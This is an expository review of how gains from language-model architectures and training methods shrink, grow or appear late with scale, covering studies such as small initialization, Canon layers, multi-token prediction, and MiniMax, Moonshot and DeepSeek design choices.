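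The prediction covered only a doubling of computation within a single run, or slightly less than a tripling in a similar test on a larger model. In pretraining, Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated nearly 200-fold. The formula also shows why very short runs can't replace long ones. When C is far below C_mid, it reduces to

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B

Before progress begins to slow, a higher ceiling and an earlier midpoint have the same effect on the curve, so no fit can separate them. A researcher can't estimate the ceiling well until training reaches that slowdown, which takes more computation for a recipe that improves steadily for longer.

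As with optimizers, a difference between methods can depend on the rest of the set-up. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues added it to their basic recipe. Removing it from the finished recipe, ScaleRL, made little difference, apparently because other parts of ScaleRL already dealt with the numerical errors. The formula that turns rewards into updates also affected the ceiling less in the finished recipe. CISPO, the formula the team chose, had a much higher ceiling than an older one called DAPO in the basic recipe, but in ScaleRL, DAPO reached about the same ceiling more slowly. The team adds that careful tuning might close the gap between methods in other cases too.

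The higher precision helped again when Khatri and colleagues trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, with the finished recipe. A team that tested this component only on the 8-billion-parameter model might have dropped it as unnecessary. Scout also passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, so the ceiling depends on the model as well as the recipe. The fitted curve assumes a fixed model, and Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers model size and pretraining to future work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses a narrower question, how best to spend the computation used to generate answers. Until such a law exists, a curve from a small model can help a developer choose a recipe for that model, but it can't guarantee that the same recipe will be best for a much larger one.

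## Architectures tested at several sizes: gains that shrink, grow or appear late

An architecture or training method that works well in a small model may fail in a large one. Researchers have documented architectural gains that shrank as models grew, others that increased, and some that could be measured only once training runs were long enough. In several cases they also found the cause, which is more useful to a developer than the trend alone.

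### Ten architectures at up to five sizes

Google's replication study compared many modifications at one model size. A year later, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, compared about ten architectures at several sizes. The team trained more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, although only one architecture was trained above 3 billion. They trained every model for the same number of steps on web text and then fine-tuned it on language-understanding tasks.

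The best architecture changed with size. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolutions (weighted sums over neighboring tokens). On SuperGLUE, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary Transformer at the two smallest sizes and lower at the three larger ones.

| Parameters (ordinary / Evolved) | Loss (ordinary / Evolved) | SuperGLUE (ordinary / Evolved) |
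|---|---|---|
| 16 million / 19 million | 2.47 / 2.45 | 56.9 / 57.1 |
| 60 million / 79 million | 2.02 / 2.04 | 65.3 / 66.2 |
| 223 million / 218 million | 1.75 / 1.79 | 74.0 / 70.5 |
| 738 million / 1.0 billion | 1.61 / 1.62 | 78.3 / 77.1 |
| 2.9 billion / 2.2 billion | 1.49 / 1.55 | 81.5 / 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer's lead at the two smallest sizes may not be real. It had 19% and 32% more parameters than the model it was compared with, which could explain an advantage of less than a point. Its later deficit is more convincing, because at the fourth size it did worse despite having about a third more parameters.

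Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results. The ordinary Transformer's loss improved fastest with computation, with a slope of 0.54, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. The researchers advised developers to be cautious about risking an expensive run on a design that changes attention drastically. That advice was sensible, but the slopes would have misled anyone deciding whether to use the Switch Transformer, the study's only mixture-of-experts model. Its slope was only 0.23, yet many of the largest open models now use mixtures of experts. The smallest Switch model already had a much lower loss than the smallest Transformer (2.01 compared with 2.47), which left less room for improvement. The largest, with about 30 billion parameters, had a higher loss than the one with 4 billion, and the researchers warn that they had scaled it badly.

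For some of these designs, loss was also a poor predictor of task performance. In the part of the model that reads the input, MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens. With 2.9 billion parameters, it reached a loss of 1.61, the same as the 738-million-parameter Transformer. But after fine-tuning, it averaged 57.3 on GLUE, another set of language tasks, compared with 86.4 for the Transformer. ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer. As it grew, its loss improved, but its score on one question-answering test fell from 77.1 to 27.3. The rule from *LLMs on the Line*, that equal loss means about equal abilities, therefore seems to fail for designs that differ enough from the Transformer.

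### A gain that faded because of a constant in the code

Training starts from random weights. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, asked whether those weights should be smaller than usual. They drew each one at random with the standard deviation

σ = d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual choice is γ = 0.5, and small initialization sets γ = 1. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, that makes the starting weights about 45 times smaller.

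Small initialization lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Hang and colleagues traced the decline to two standard parts of the architecture. A team with only the loss results would have dropped the idea as one that doesn't scale.

One was RMS normalization, which divides a vector of internal signals h by its typical size:

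RMSNorm(h) = h / √(mean of h² + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is commonly set to 0.00001. In a model 2,048 wide with standard starting weights, the mean of h² begins at about 0.0005, so ε hardly matters. With small initialization, the mean begins at about 0.00000024, roughly forty times smaller than ε. The formula then divides by far too large a number, so the normalized signal starts at about 0.15 instead of 1. For the 0.1-billion-parameter model, which is only 768 wide, the same calculation gives a starting signal of 0.38. The error therefore grows with model width, which looks like a gain that fades with scale. Reducing ε to 10^−12 lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 with small initialization, but only 0.001 with standard initialization.

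The other obstacle was the attention sink, language models' tendency to put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Small initialization made this worse. The researchers added a learned gate that can turn down the output of each attention head, which lowered the loss by a further 0.047 with small initialization and by 0.004 without it. These differences add up to a gain of about 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, more than the small model's original 0.05. The researchers estimate that the repaired method is equivalent to a 79% increase in model size. They found the same pattern of decline and recovery in mixture-of-experts models with up to 3 billion parameters.

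The two repairs, the smaller ε and the gate, also show how testing one change at a time can miss an improvement. Most of their benefit appears only in combination with small initialization, so a team that tested each one alone in an ordinary model would have found it nearly worthless and rejected it.

The size of the gain is less certain than its cause. Both initializations used GPT-3's learning rates. Wen and colleagues found that such settings can slow AdamW by up to a factor of two, and better tuning might help one initialization more than the other. Every model was also trained on the same 36 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 390 tokens per parameter and the largest 24. This difference may explain some of the original decline.

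### The Transformer's growing lead

The Transformer is the best-documented example of a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower, better loss of 4.4.

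These results follow from the exponents. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the researchers fitted these curves:

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

By the formula for G in the first section, the gain grows as C raised to the power (0.093 − 0.067)/0.067, or 0.39. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the two curves are extended to smaller amounts of computation, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in a small fraction of a second. In this case, a small experiment would have identified the better architecture but badly underestimated its advantage at larger scales.

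Other changes to the Transformer since 2017 brought much less. Gundlach and colleagues tested them one at a time on a model with 3.6 million parameters:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of the older activation GeLU | 1.17 |
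| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes to normalization, position encoding, activation and schedule gives 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33 according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 according to individual training runs. With the switch from the LSTM included, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. A laboratory that multiplies the gains from separate small tests will therefore overestimate the combined gain, even if every individual result is correct.

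The researchers call these smaller changes independent of scale because the exponent was 0.093 with them and 0.089 without them. This is nearly right, since by the same formula the difference would raise the gain by a factor of 1.9 over a millionfold increase in computation. That is useful but much smaller than the factor of about 200 for the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

They identify one other change that depends strongly on scale, the move from Kaplan's rule for dividing computation between parameters and data to Hoffmann's. They calculated its value from Hoffmann's loss formula rather than by training models. By this calculation, Hoffmann's rule brings a gain of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but about 7 at 10^23, so researchers had little chance of noticing Kaplan's mistake in small runs.

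Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better division of computation 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that much of the apparently steady progress came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as the amount of computation grew, rather than from new ideas.

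The total is very uncertain because the models had at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller than measured, with the curves still matching the data at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, and its training signal in these experiments reached back only 32 tokens. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every variation the researchers tried.

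The extrapolation also stops well short of the real frontier. The study's first version, which the researchers' laboratory, MIT FutureTech, summarized in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the "2025 compute frontier" at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla used about three times that much in 2022, and Grok 4 about 2,500 times as much. According to the revised version, its frontier follows the trend among notable models rather than the largest run at each date.

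A growing gain over an old baseline can also be mistaken for continuing invention. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with model size, even if nobody has a new idea. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary Transformers trained with the same computation.

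That last result assumes that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2. Forethought, a research organization, disputes this in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), citing two studies in which the gain increases with computation. Their estimates of its size differ, with one putting it at 20 for 10^20 FLOP and the other at only 7 for 10^22. If the gain does grow, scale-dependent changes account for even more of past progress than the 88%.

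### A gain lost in the noise

Some gains are hard to see in small experiments because the differences between random seeds are larger. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports such a case with Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it. If h_t is the vector that the model holds for token t, the layer replaces it with

h′_t = h_t + w₀⊙h_t + w₁⊙h_(t−1) + w₂⊙h_(t−2) + w₃⊙h_(t−3)

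Each w is a learned vector of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The full version applies this at four points in every Transformer layer and increases the number of parameters by less than 0.2%.

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada". To predict "Lovelace" next, the model has to find what followed the first "Ada". Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so the surname can't be read from the position of the first "Ada". One layer must therefore copy information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace", where a later layer can find it. A Canon layer makes that copy directly and leaves attention free for more distant connections.

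In an earlier study, Allen-Zhu added these layers to models with 1.3 billion parameters and trained them on 100 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is large for academic work. The improvement was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds.

The later study consists of 64 runs with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen compare ordinary Transformers with Transformers that have Canon layers, each at its two best learning rates. In all four combinations of size and training length, the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run on the average of 13 benchmarks. Allen-Zhu expressed the gain in tokens by measuring how early the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table gives the saving for the 1-trillion-token runs. It also covers gated linear attention, an alternative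 to ordinary attention that stores past text in a fixed-size memory.

| Parameters | Tokens saved, Transformer | Tokens saved, gated linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 32% | 40% |
| 8 billion | 28% | 24% |

Whether the modification's benefit shrinks with scale depends on the architecture. For Transformers, the saving is roughly constant and corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4 at 8 billion parameters. For gated linear attention, the gain falls from 2.6 to 1.3 over the same range of model sizes.

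The Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters benefited too, once it was trained on at least ten times as many tokens. Something other than size therefore kept the gain from appearing in the earlier experiment. The later runs were longer and used better text, and Allen-Zhu can't say which change mattered.

The gain is well supported, but the figure of 30% is only approximate. MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, while the Canon model's final advantage at 8 billion parameters was 1.8 points. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds, because one run at that size cost about $100,000. The Canon models also used a different position encoding, which may have contributed to the gain. A simple implementation of the extra layers slowed training by about 13%, which would reduce a 30% saving to about 20%, although a better one cut the slowdown to 2–3%.

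### Why tiny models on artificial tasks detected it

Allen-Zhu first found the benefit of Canon layers in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model has to follow a chain of links between names in its input.

Such tasks can detect a difference that benchmarks miss because the training data contain the skill in concentrated form. A small model gets enough examples to learn it, and a better architecture learns it sooner. Ordinary web text teaches the same skill very slowly. Allen-Zhu told the large models when three people were born, matched each with a new person of the same age, and asked for the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing is right a third of the time. After a trillion tokens, nearly every model was still close to that level, where the test can't show which architecture is better. Even the Transformers with 8 billion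 parameters reached only about 50%.

Standard benchmarks also measure stored knowledge more than the use of information in the prompt. Models with linear attention matched or beat Transformers on the 13-benchmark average. Allen-Zhu then gave the models five people's birth years, mixed with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. The best linear model with 8 billion parameters was right 68% of the time, while both Transformers of that size exceeded 97%. A developer who chose an architecture by the benchmark average would have missed this serious weakness.

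The artificial tasks correctly predicted that Canon layers would help Transformers and which linear models would benefit most, but not how large the saving would be. Their prediction that Transformers learn to follow links faster than linear models remains unconfirmed, because hardly any of the large models learned to follow links.

Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and the Canon layers, so the layers' success is weaker evidence that the tasks predict results in large models than a correct prediction about someone else's idea would be. To use the tasks as a filter, a developer would also need to know how often ideas that do well on them fail in large models. If such failures are rare, the tasks would be very valuable, because each run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a large-model run.

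### Worse in small models, better in large ones

Multi-token prediction did harm in small models and helped in larger ones. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, added extra output heads so that the model predicts the next n tokens at once, usually four. The loss at each position is the sum of the separate losses:

L = −log P(x_(t+1)) − log P(x_(t+2)) − … − log P(x_(t+n))

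Training a model to predict several words ahead, instead of only the next one, is meant to make it plan further. Researchers tested this on models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on at least 91 billion tokens of computer code. The small models solved fewer programming problems than same-sized models trained to predict only the next word, but the large ones solved more. At 13 billion parameters, they solved 12% more problems on one test and 17% more on another. The researchers suggest that earlier work overlooked the method because it is useful only at scale.

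The design of the comparison may have caused part of the harm. To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the body of the model for every head they added. Losing three layers hurts a shallow model more than a deep one, so the small models might have done better if the comparison had accounted for the added heads differently.

The benefit also varied with the task and the length of training, so a larger model did not guarantee a gain. Among models with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, one that predicted two tokens at once did no better than the baseline on multiple-choice tests, and one that predicted four did slightly worse. On school mathematics, two-token prediction beat the baseline after 200 billion training tokens but was behind it after 500 billion.

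Extrapolating from one artificial test would have wrongly suggested that two-token prediction is useless in large models. Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete a made-up name that had already appeared. Two-token prediction helped a great deal in the smallest models, but the advantage had disappeared at 100 million parameters.

Multi-token prediction has continued to give negative results at small scale. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, tested DeepSeek-V3's version in a small model trained on 60 billion tokens and found ordinary next-token prediction more effective overall. Developers of large models have still adopted the method, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The developers may have wanted it mainly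 for speed. The extra heads can predict several tokens ahead, which the main head then checks together, and in the original experiments this made the model three times as fast at writing code. A comparison by loss would not have measured that speedup.

Teoh also found a flaw in the standard method that becomes more harmful with scale. Suppose that an extra head predicts the token two places ahead, with probabilities p, and that the text actually continues with x. Training adjusts the head according to the difference between them, which splits into two parts:

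p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

Here q is the prediction that the main head makes for the same token one step later, when it has seen more of the text. The difference p − q pulls the extra head toward this better-informed prediction. The remainder, q − x, combines the main head's error with the randomness in which of several plausible words the writer used. As models improve, the error shrinks but the randomness does not, so more of the remainder is noise.

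Teoh's method removes the remainder from the training of the extra heads and the body of the model. In models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, it improved next-token prediction at every size, but it improved the extra heads' predictions only from 689 million parameters upward. This second gain plausibly appeared late because matching the main head is a good goal only once the main head is good enough.

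### The right result for the wrong reason

Sometimes a gain found at small scale survives at larger scale, but the original explanation for it turns out to be wrong. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before training on real text. These sequences might be brackets of several kinds that open and close in overlapping order. Earlier studies found that pre-pretraining makes later training more efficient, and they attributed the benefit to a head start in learning grammar. None of these studies used models with more than a billion parameters, and most used less than 2 billion tokens.

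*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gain from training first on bracket sequences persists in models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. There were good reasons to expect it to disappear, since large models learn grammar easily from text and longer training might erase the effects of an unusual start. Across four mixtures of training text, 500 steps on bracket sequences raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text changed the score by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points. At 3 billion parameters, the method saved at least 21 billion tokens. The gain was still positive at 7 billion, though only one mixture was tested at that size.

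The evidence did not support the grammatical explanation, because models that scored better on the benchmarks were not consistently better at grammar. The artificial tasks that helped were the ones that made a model better at retrieving words from much earlier in a text. A researcher who believed the original explanation might have predicted the wrong outcome at scale, or spent effort designing more grammatical sequences. Knowing why a method works is therefore useful, as it was for small initialization.

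Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one comparison, at 3 billion parameters, with different random seeds. The gain depended on the data: with one of the four mixtures, there was no improvement at 3 billion parameters and a loss of 0.5 points at 1 billion.

### Errors in both directions

Relying on small tests can therefore lead developers to adopt a change that does harm at larger scale, or to reject one that would have helped. Data filtering is another example of the first mistake. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that removing low-quality text improves models trained with little computation, but that with enough computation it is best to remove nothing.

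A developer who wrongly accepts a modification will probably discover the mistake in the next, larger run, but a wrongly rejected modification never gets a larger run that could reveal the error. The published examples of late gains come from people who pursued an idea despite poor early results or had a separate reason to believe in it. A count of these known cases would therefore be too low, and nobody knows by how much.

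More lenient screening in small models would find few of the ideas that help only in large ones. Suppose a team tests 100 modifications in small models. Five help at every scale, five help only in large models, and 90 never help. If the team keeps everything that beats the baseline by two standard deviations of the noise, about two of the 90 useless ideas will pass by luck, and almost certainly none of the five that help only in large models. Lowering the threshold to one standard deviation lets through about 12 more useless ideas and, on average, less than one of those five. The small runs contain no useful information about those five ideas, however carefully the team measures the results. To find them, the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as an artificial task that isolates the relevant skill, an explanation of why size should matter, or a larger run.

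## What developers report from large training runs

Few researchers outside the large companies can test an idea on a model with more than a few billion parameters, so most public evidence about larger models comes from what their developers choose to publish. The most detailed accounts now come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights.

### MiniMax tries linear attention and gives it up

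In full attention, every token compares itself with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, each token t adds the product of two vectors, its key k and its value v, to a matrix M, and the model reads the matrix with a query q:

M_t = M_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

output = q_tᵀ M_t

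If each vector has 128 entries, M holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is, while full attention would keep 25.6 million after 100,000 tokens. That much compression is likely to lose some information.

The Chinese company MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid model, with a linear method called Lightning Attention in most layers and full attention in the rest. Haohai Sun, MiniMax's head of pretraining, reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025) that small hybrid models matched full attention on the leading benchmarks of the time, which covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and long texts. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts to reach an answer. MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer for its next model, M2.

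The small tests may have missed a weakness that was already there. A three-hop question requires three correct look-ups in a row, so a model that gets each look-up right 99% of the time answers 97% of such questions, and one that gets each right 95% of the time answers 86%. But if small models can't answer multi-hop questions at all, both designs score near zero and look equal. Allen-Zhu's linear models had a related weakness in retrieving facts from long prompts. Neither Sun's post nor the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), gives the sizes of the hybrid models or their multi-hop scores, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

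MiniMax then developed proxy metrics, tests that take less computation and were meant to detect the weakness early, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not trust the result, because nobody at the company had tested whether the proxies still predicted real performance at an even larger scale. Harder tasks also require far more computation to distinguish a real difference between two models from noise, which is a problem for research meant to save computation.

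Sun describes two other problems and writes that "you never really know what's going to happen until you scale up." MiniMax ran into serious numerical precision errors when it trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning, and linear attention is much more sensitive to low precision than full attention is. The training data also keeps changing, so an experiment on last month's mixture of text might give the opposite result today.

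### A weakness that only long texts revealed

MiniMax did publish numbers for sliding-window attention, another alternative that uses less compute than full attention and that it rejected for M2. In this design, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The company took models with full attention, replaced some of it with sliding windows, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table compares the two designs at M2's full size, about 230 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active per token.

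| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieving several items, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating into English with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A team that tested only general knowledge, mathematics and texts of up to 32,000 tokens would have seen no difference. After further training on example answers, the gap grew on tasks with long inputs. The sliding-window model fell from 32.5 to 21.0 on one customer-service test, though it gained 5 points on another.

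These numbers are weak evidence about linear attention, which MiniMax had used in its earlier hybrid. They also come from models that were converted to sliding windows, not trained with them from the start. Sun's team found that attention heads which retrieve distant information form early in pretraining and that later training hardly changes them. A model that trains with sliding windows from the start might learn to rely on its remaining full-attention layers for that retrieval. Sun points readers to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, which use sliding windows.

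### MiniMax tries again with sparse attention

Sun's post appeared in October 2025. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) recounts that by May 2026 MiniMax was already previewing a new efficient method. MiniMax's next model, M3, has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

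In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small scoring component compares the current token with all earlier tokens and divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. It gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token and selects 16 blocks, always including the current one. The main attention then works as usual, but only on the selected blocks, which contain at most 2,048 tokens. Because each block is either selected or not, the ordinary loss can't train the scoring component, so the researchers train it to imitate the main attention's weights.

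This method can reach a relevant passage anywhere in the text, unlike a sliding window, and it doesn't compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. With a million tokens of text, it cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 28. In practice, reading the input became 14 times faster and writing the answer 7.6 times faster.

This time MiniMax tested the idea against a large control. Lai and colleagues trained three models on 3 trillion tokens each. Each model had 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, so each run took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. One model used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The first two had nearly identical training losses.

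The model trained with sparse attention from the start beat the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 accuracy tests in the paper, and the converted model beat it on 14. The 24 wins are surprising because sparse attention uses less of the text. They probably reflect some luck, since each design had only one run. The two sparse models differed by 9 points on one test of reading web pages.

After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on a set of retrieval tests at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It scored 1 point lower on following chains of variables through a text, the task in the set closest to multi-hop reasoning, and 2.1 points lower on tests of ranking and using retrieved documents. The researchers list closing the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as future work. In its release post, MiniMax claims only that sparse attention matched full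 attention on "the vast majority of capabilities".

M3 therefore doesn't show that Sun was wrong about the first hybrid, since the two methods discard different information. Other developers have had more success with linear attention. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, uses its own linear method in 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The two companies use different update rules and different shares of full attention, so one hybrid's failure at scale is weak evidence against the whole class.

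### Attention scores that grew out of control in Kimi K2

Moonshot also had a problem with Muon, the optimizer whose measured speedups vary widely between studies. According to its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000 when it trained a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, using ordinary Muon. This growth in attention scores is one of the two instabilities, described earlier, that Wortsman and colleagues produced in small models.

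Moonshot could not easily use the common remedy, QK-Norm, because it needs the complete keys. K2 stores keys in compressed form and never computes them in full when it generates text. The company instead changed the weights directly. After each training step, it checks the largest score S in every attention head. If S exceeds 100, it calculates

γ = 100 / S

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. For a score of 400, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights are halved and the score falls to 100. (Some weights that several heads share need slightly different treatment.)

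Moonshot trained K2, which has about 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. The training method limited attention scores to 100. The largest scores stayed at that limit early on and then fell below it, so the limit had no effect after roughly the first third of training. It was only ever applied to about one attention head in eight.

The full K2 training run was stable with clipping. Moonshot did not train a second K2 without it, so we can't know what would have happened, but the scores that revealed the problem in the medium-sized, 53-billion-parameter model make trouble seem likely. To check that clipping does no harm, Moonshot compared 3-billion-parameter models with and without it. At that size it had to lower the limit to 30 to make the test severe, and the losses were practically the same.

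Muon's success at Moonshot may also have depended on circumstances other developers don't share. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, point out that Muon's extra calculation grows with the cube of a matrix's width, while AdamW's work grows only with the number of parameters. Splitting matrices between chips slows Muon further, because it needs each matrix in one place. K2 consists mostly of small matrices, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model between chips happened to suit Muon. For a 7-billion-parameter model on four chips, Amsel and colleagues found that Muon's optimizer step took 26 times as long as AdamW's, which they reduced to 4 times. The comparison excludes the rest of the training step.

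### Hyper-connections: a small amplification in every layer

An ordinary residual connection carries one stream of signals past each layer. Hyper-connections widen it to several streams, usually four, and let the model learn how to mix them:

X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

X holds the streams and F is the ordinary layer. A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. In DeepSeek's preliminary tests, the full method lowered the loss by 0.027, and B alone accounted for 0.022.

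B is the most useful part of the design, but it can also make training unstable. *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper by Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), reports training a 27-billion-parameter model whose loss surged at about step 12,000. A signal from an early layer passes through the B of every later layer, so any amplification compounds. The combined amplification reached about 3,000. In a network with 60 sublayers, an average amplification of only 14% per sublayer would produce that total. With 30 sublayers, the same 14% would give a factor of about 55, which helps explain why a shallow test model can appear stable.

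DeepSeek addressed this by restricting B to matrices whose entries are never negative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can only blend the streams, and the product of many such matrices has the same property. The program approximates this constraint by making all entries positive and then rescaling columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The largest combined amplification fell to about 1.6.

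| Test, 27 billion parameters | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | Constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

The unconstrained version still finished training and beat the baseline on all eight of the paper's benchmarks. Its gain had survived, but a developer planning a much longer and deeper run could not rely on it. The constrained version ended with a loss 0.021 below the baseline's and made training 6.7% slower. According to the exponents in the first section, training the baseline with 6.7% more computation would lower its loss by well under 0.01, so the change seems worth the extra training time.

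Xie and colleagues also compared the constrained version with the baseline at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the advantage shrank only slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections may have failed in Tencent's replication because the method needs a very large model, and they write that DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, used it. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), contradicts the claim about V3. It lists the constrained version among V4's upgrades over V3 and describes it as a replacement for conventional residual connections. The gain at 3 billion parameters also makes model size an unlikely explanation for the failure, and Tencent's reduced implementation a better one.

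DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, so the constrained method can work at that size. But V4 also uses new attention mechanisms, the Muon optimizer and a different way of choosing experts, so we can't tell from its scores how much the new connections contributed.

### Attention residuals: a gain at Moonshot, a failure at Tencent

Moonshot changed the residual connection in another way. Ordinary connections add up the outputs of all earlier layers with equal weight, so the sum grows with depth and each new layer makes less difference to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each layer choose. In the notation of *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), the input to sublayer l is a weighted average of the token embedding and the contributions v_r of all earlier sublayers:

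h_l = Σ π_r v_r, with π_r proportional to exp(w_l · Norm(v_r))

The vector w_l is learned. Storing every contribution takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version, which first sums the contributions within each group of layers.

Moonshot tested the block version with a proper control. According to Raschka, in *Attention Residuals* the company trained two models from scratch, each with 48 billion parameters (3 billion active), on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP per run. The new connections improved the score on every task that Chen and colleagues tested. MMLU rose from 73.5 to 74.6, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 7.5-point gain is about one and a half standard errors, too little to rely on alone.

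The estimate based on loss is more modest. In scaling experiments on smaller models, the new connections gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.25, consistently across model sizes. Raschka puts their training overhead in Kimi K3 at about 4%, which would leave a net gain of about 1.2.

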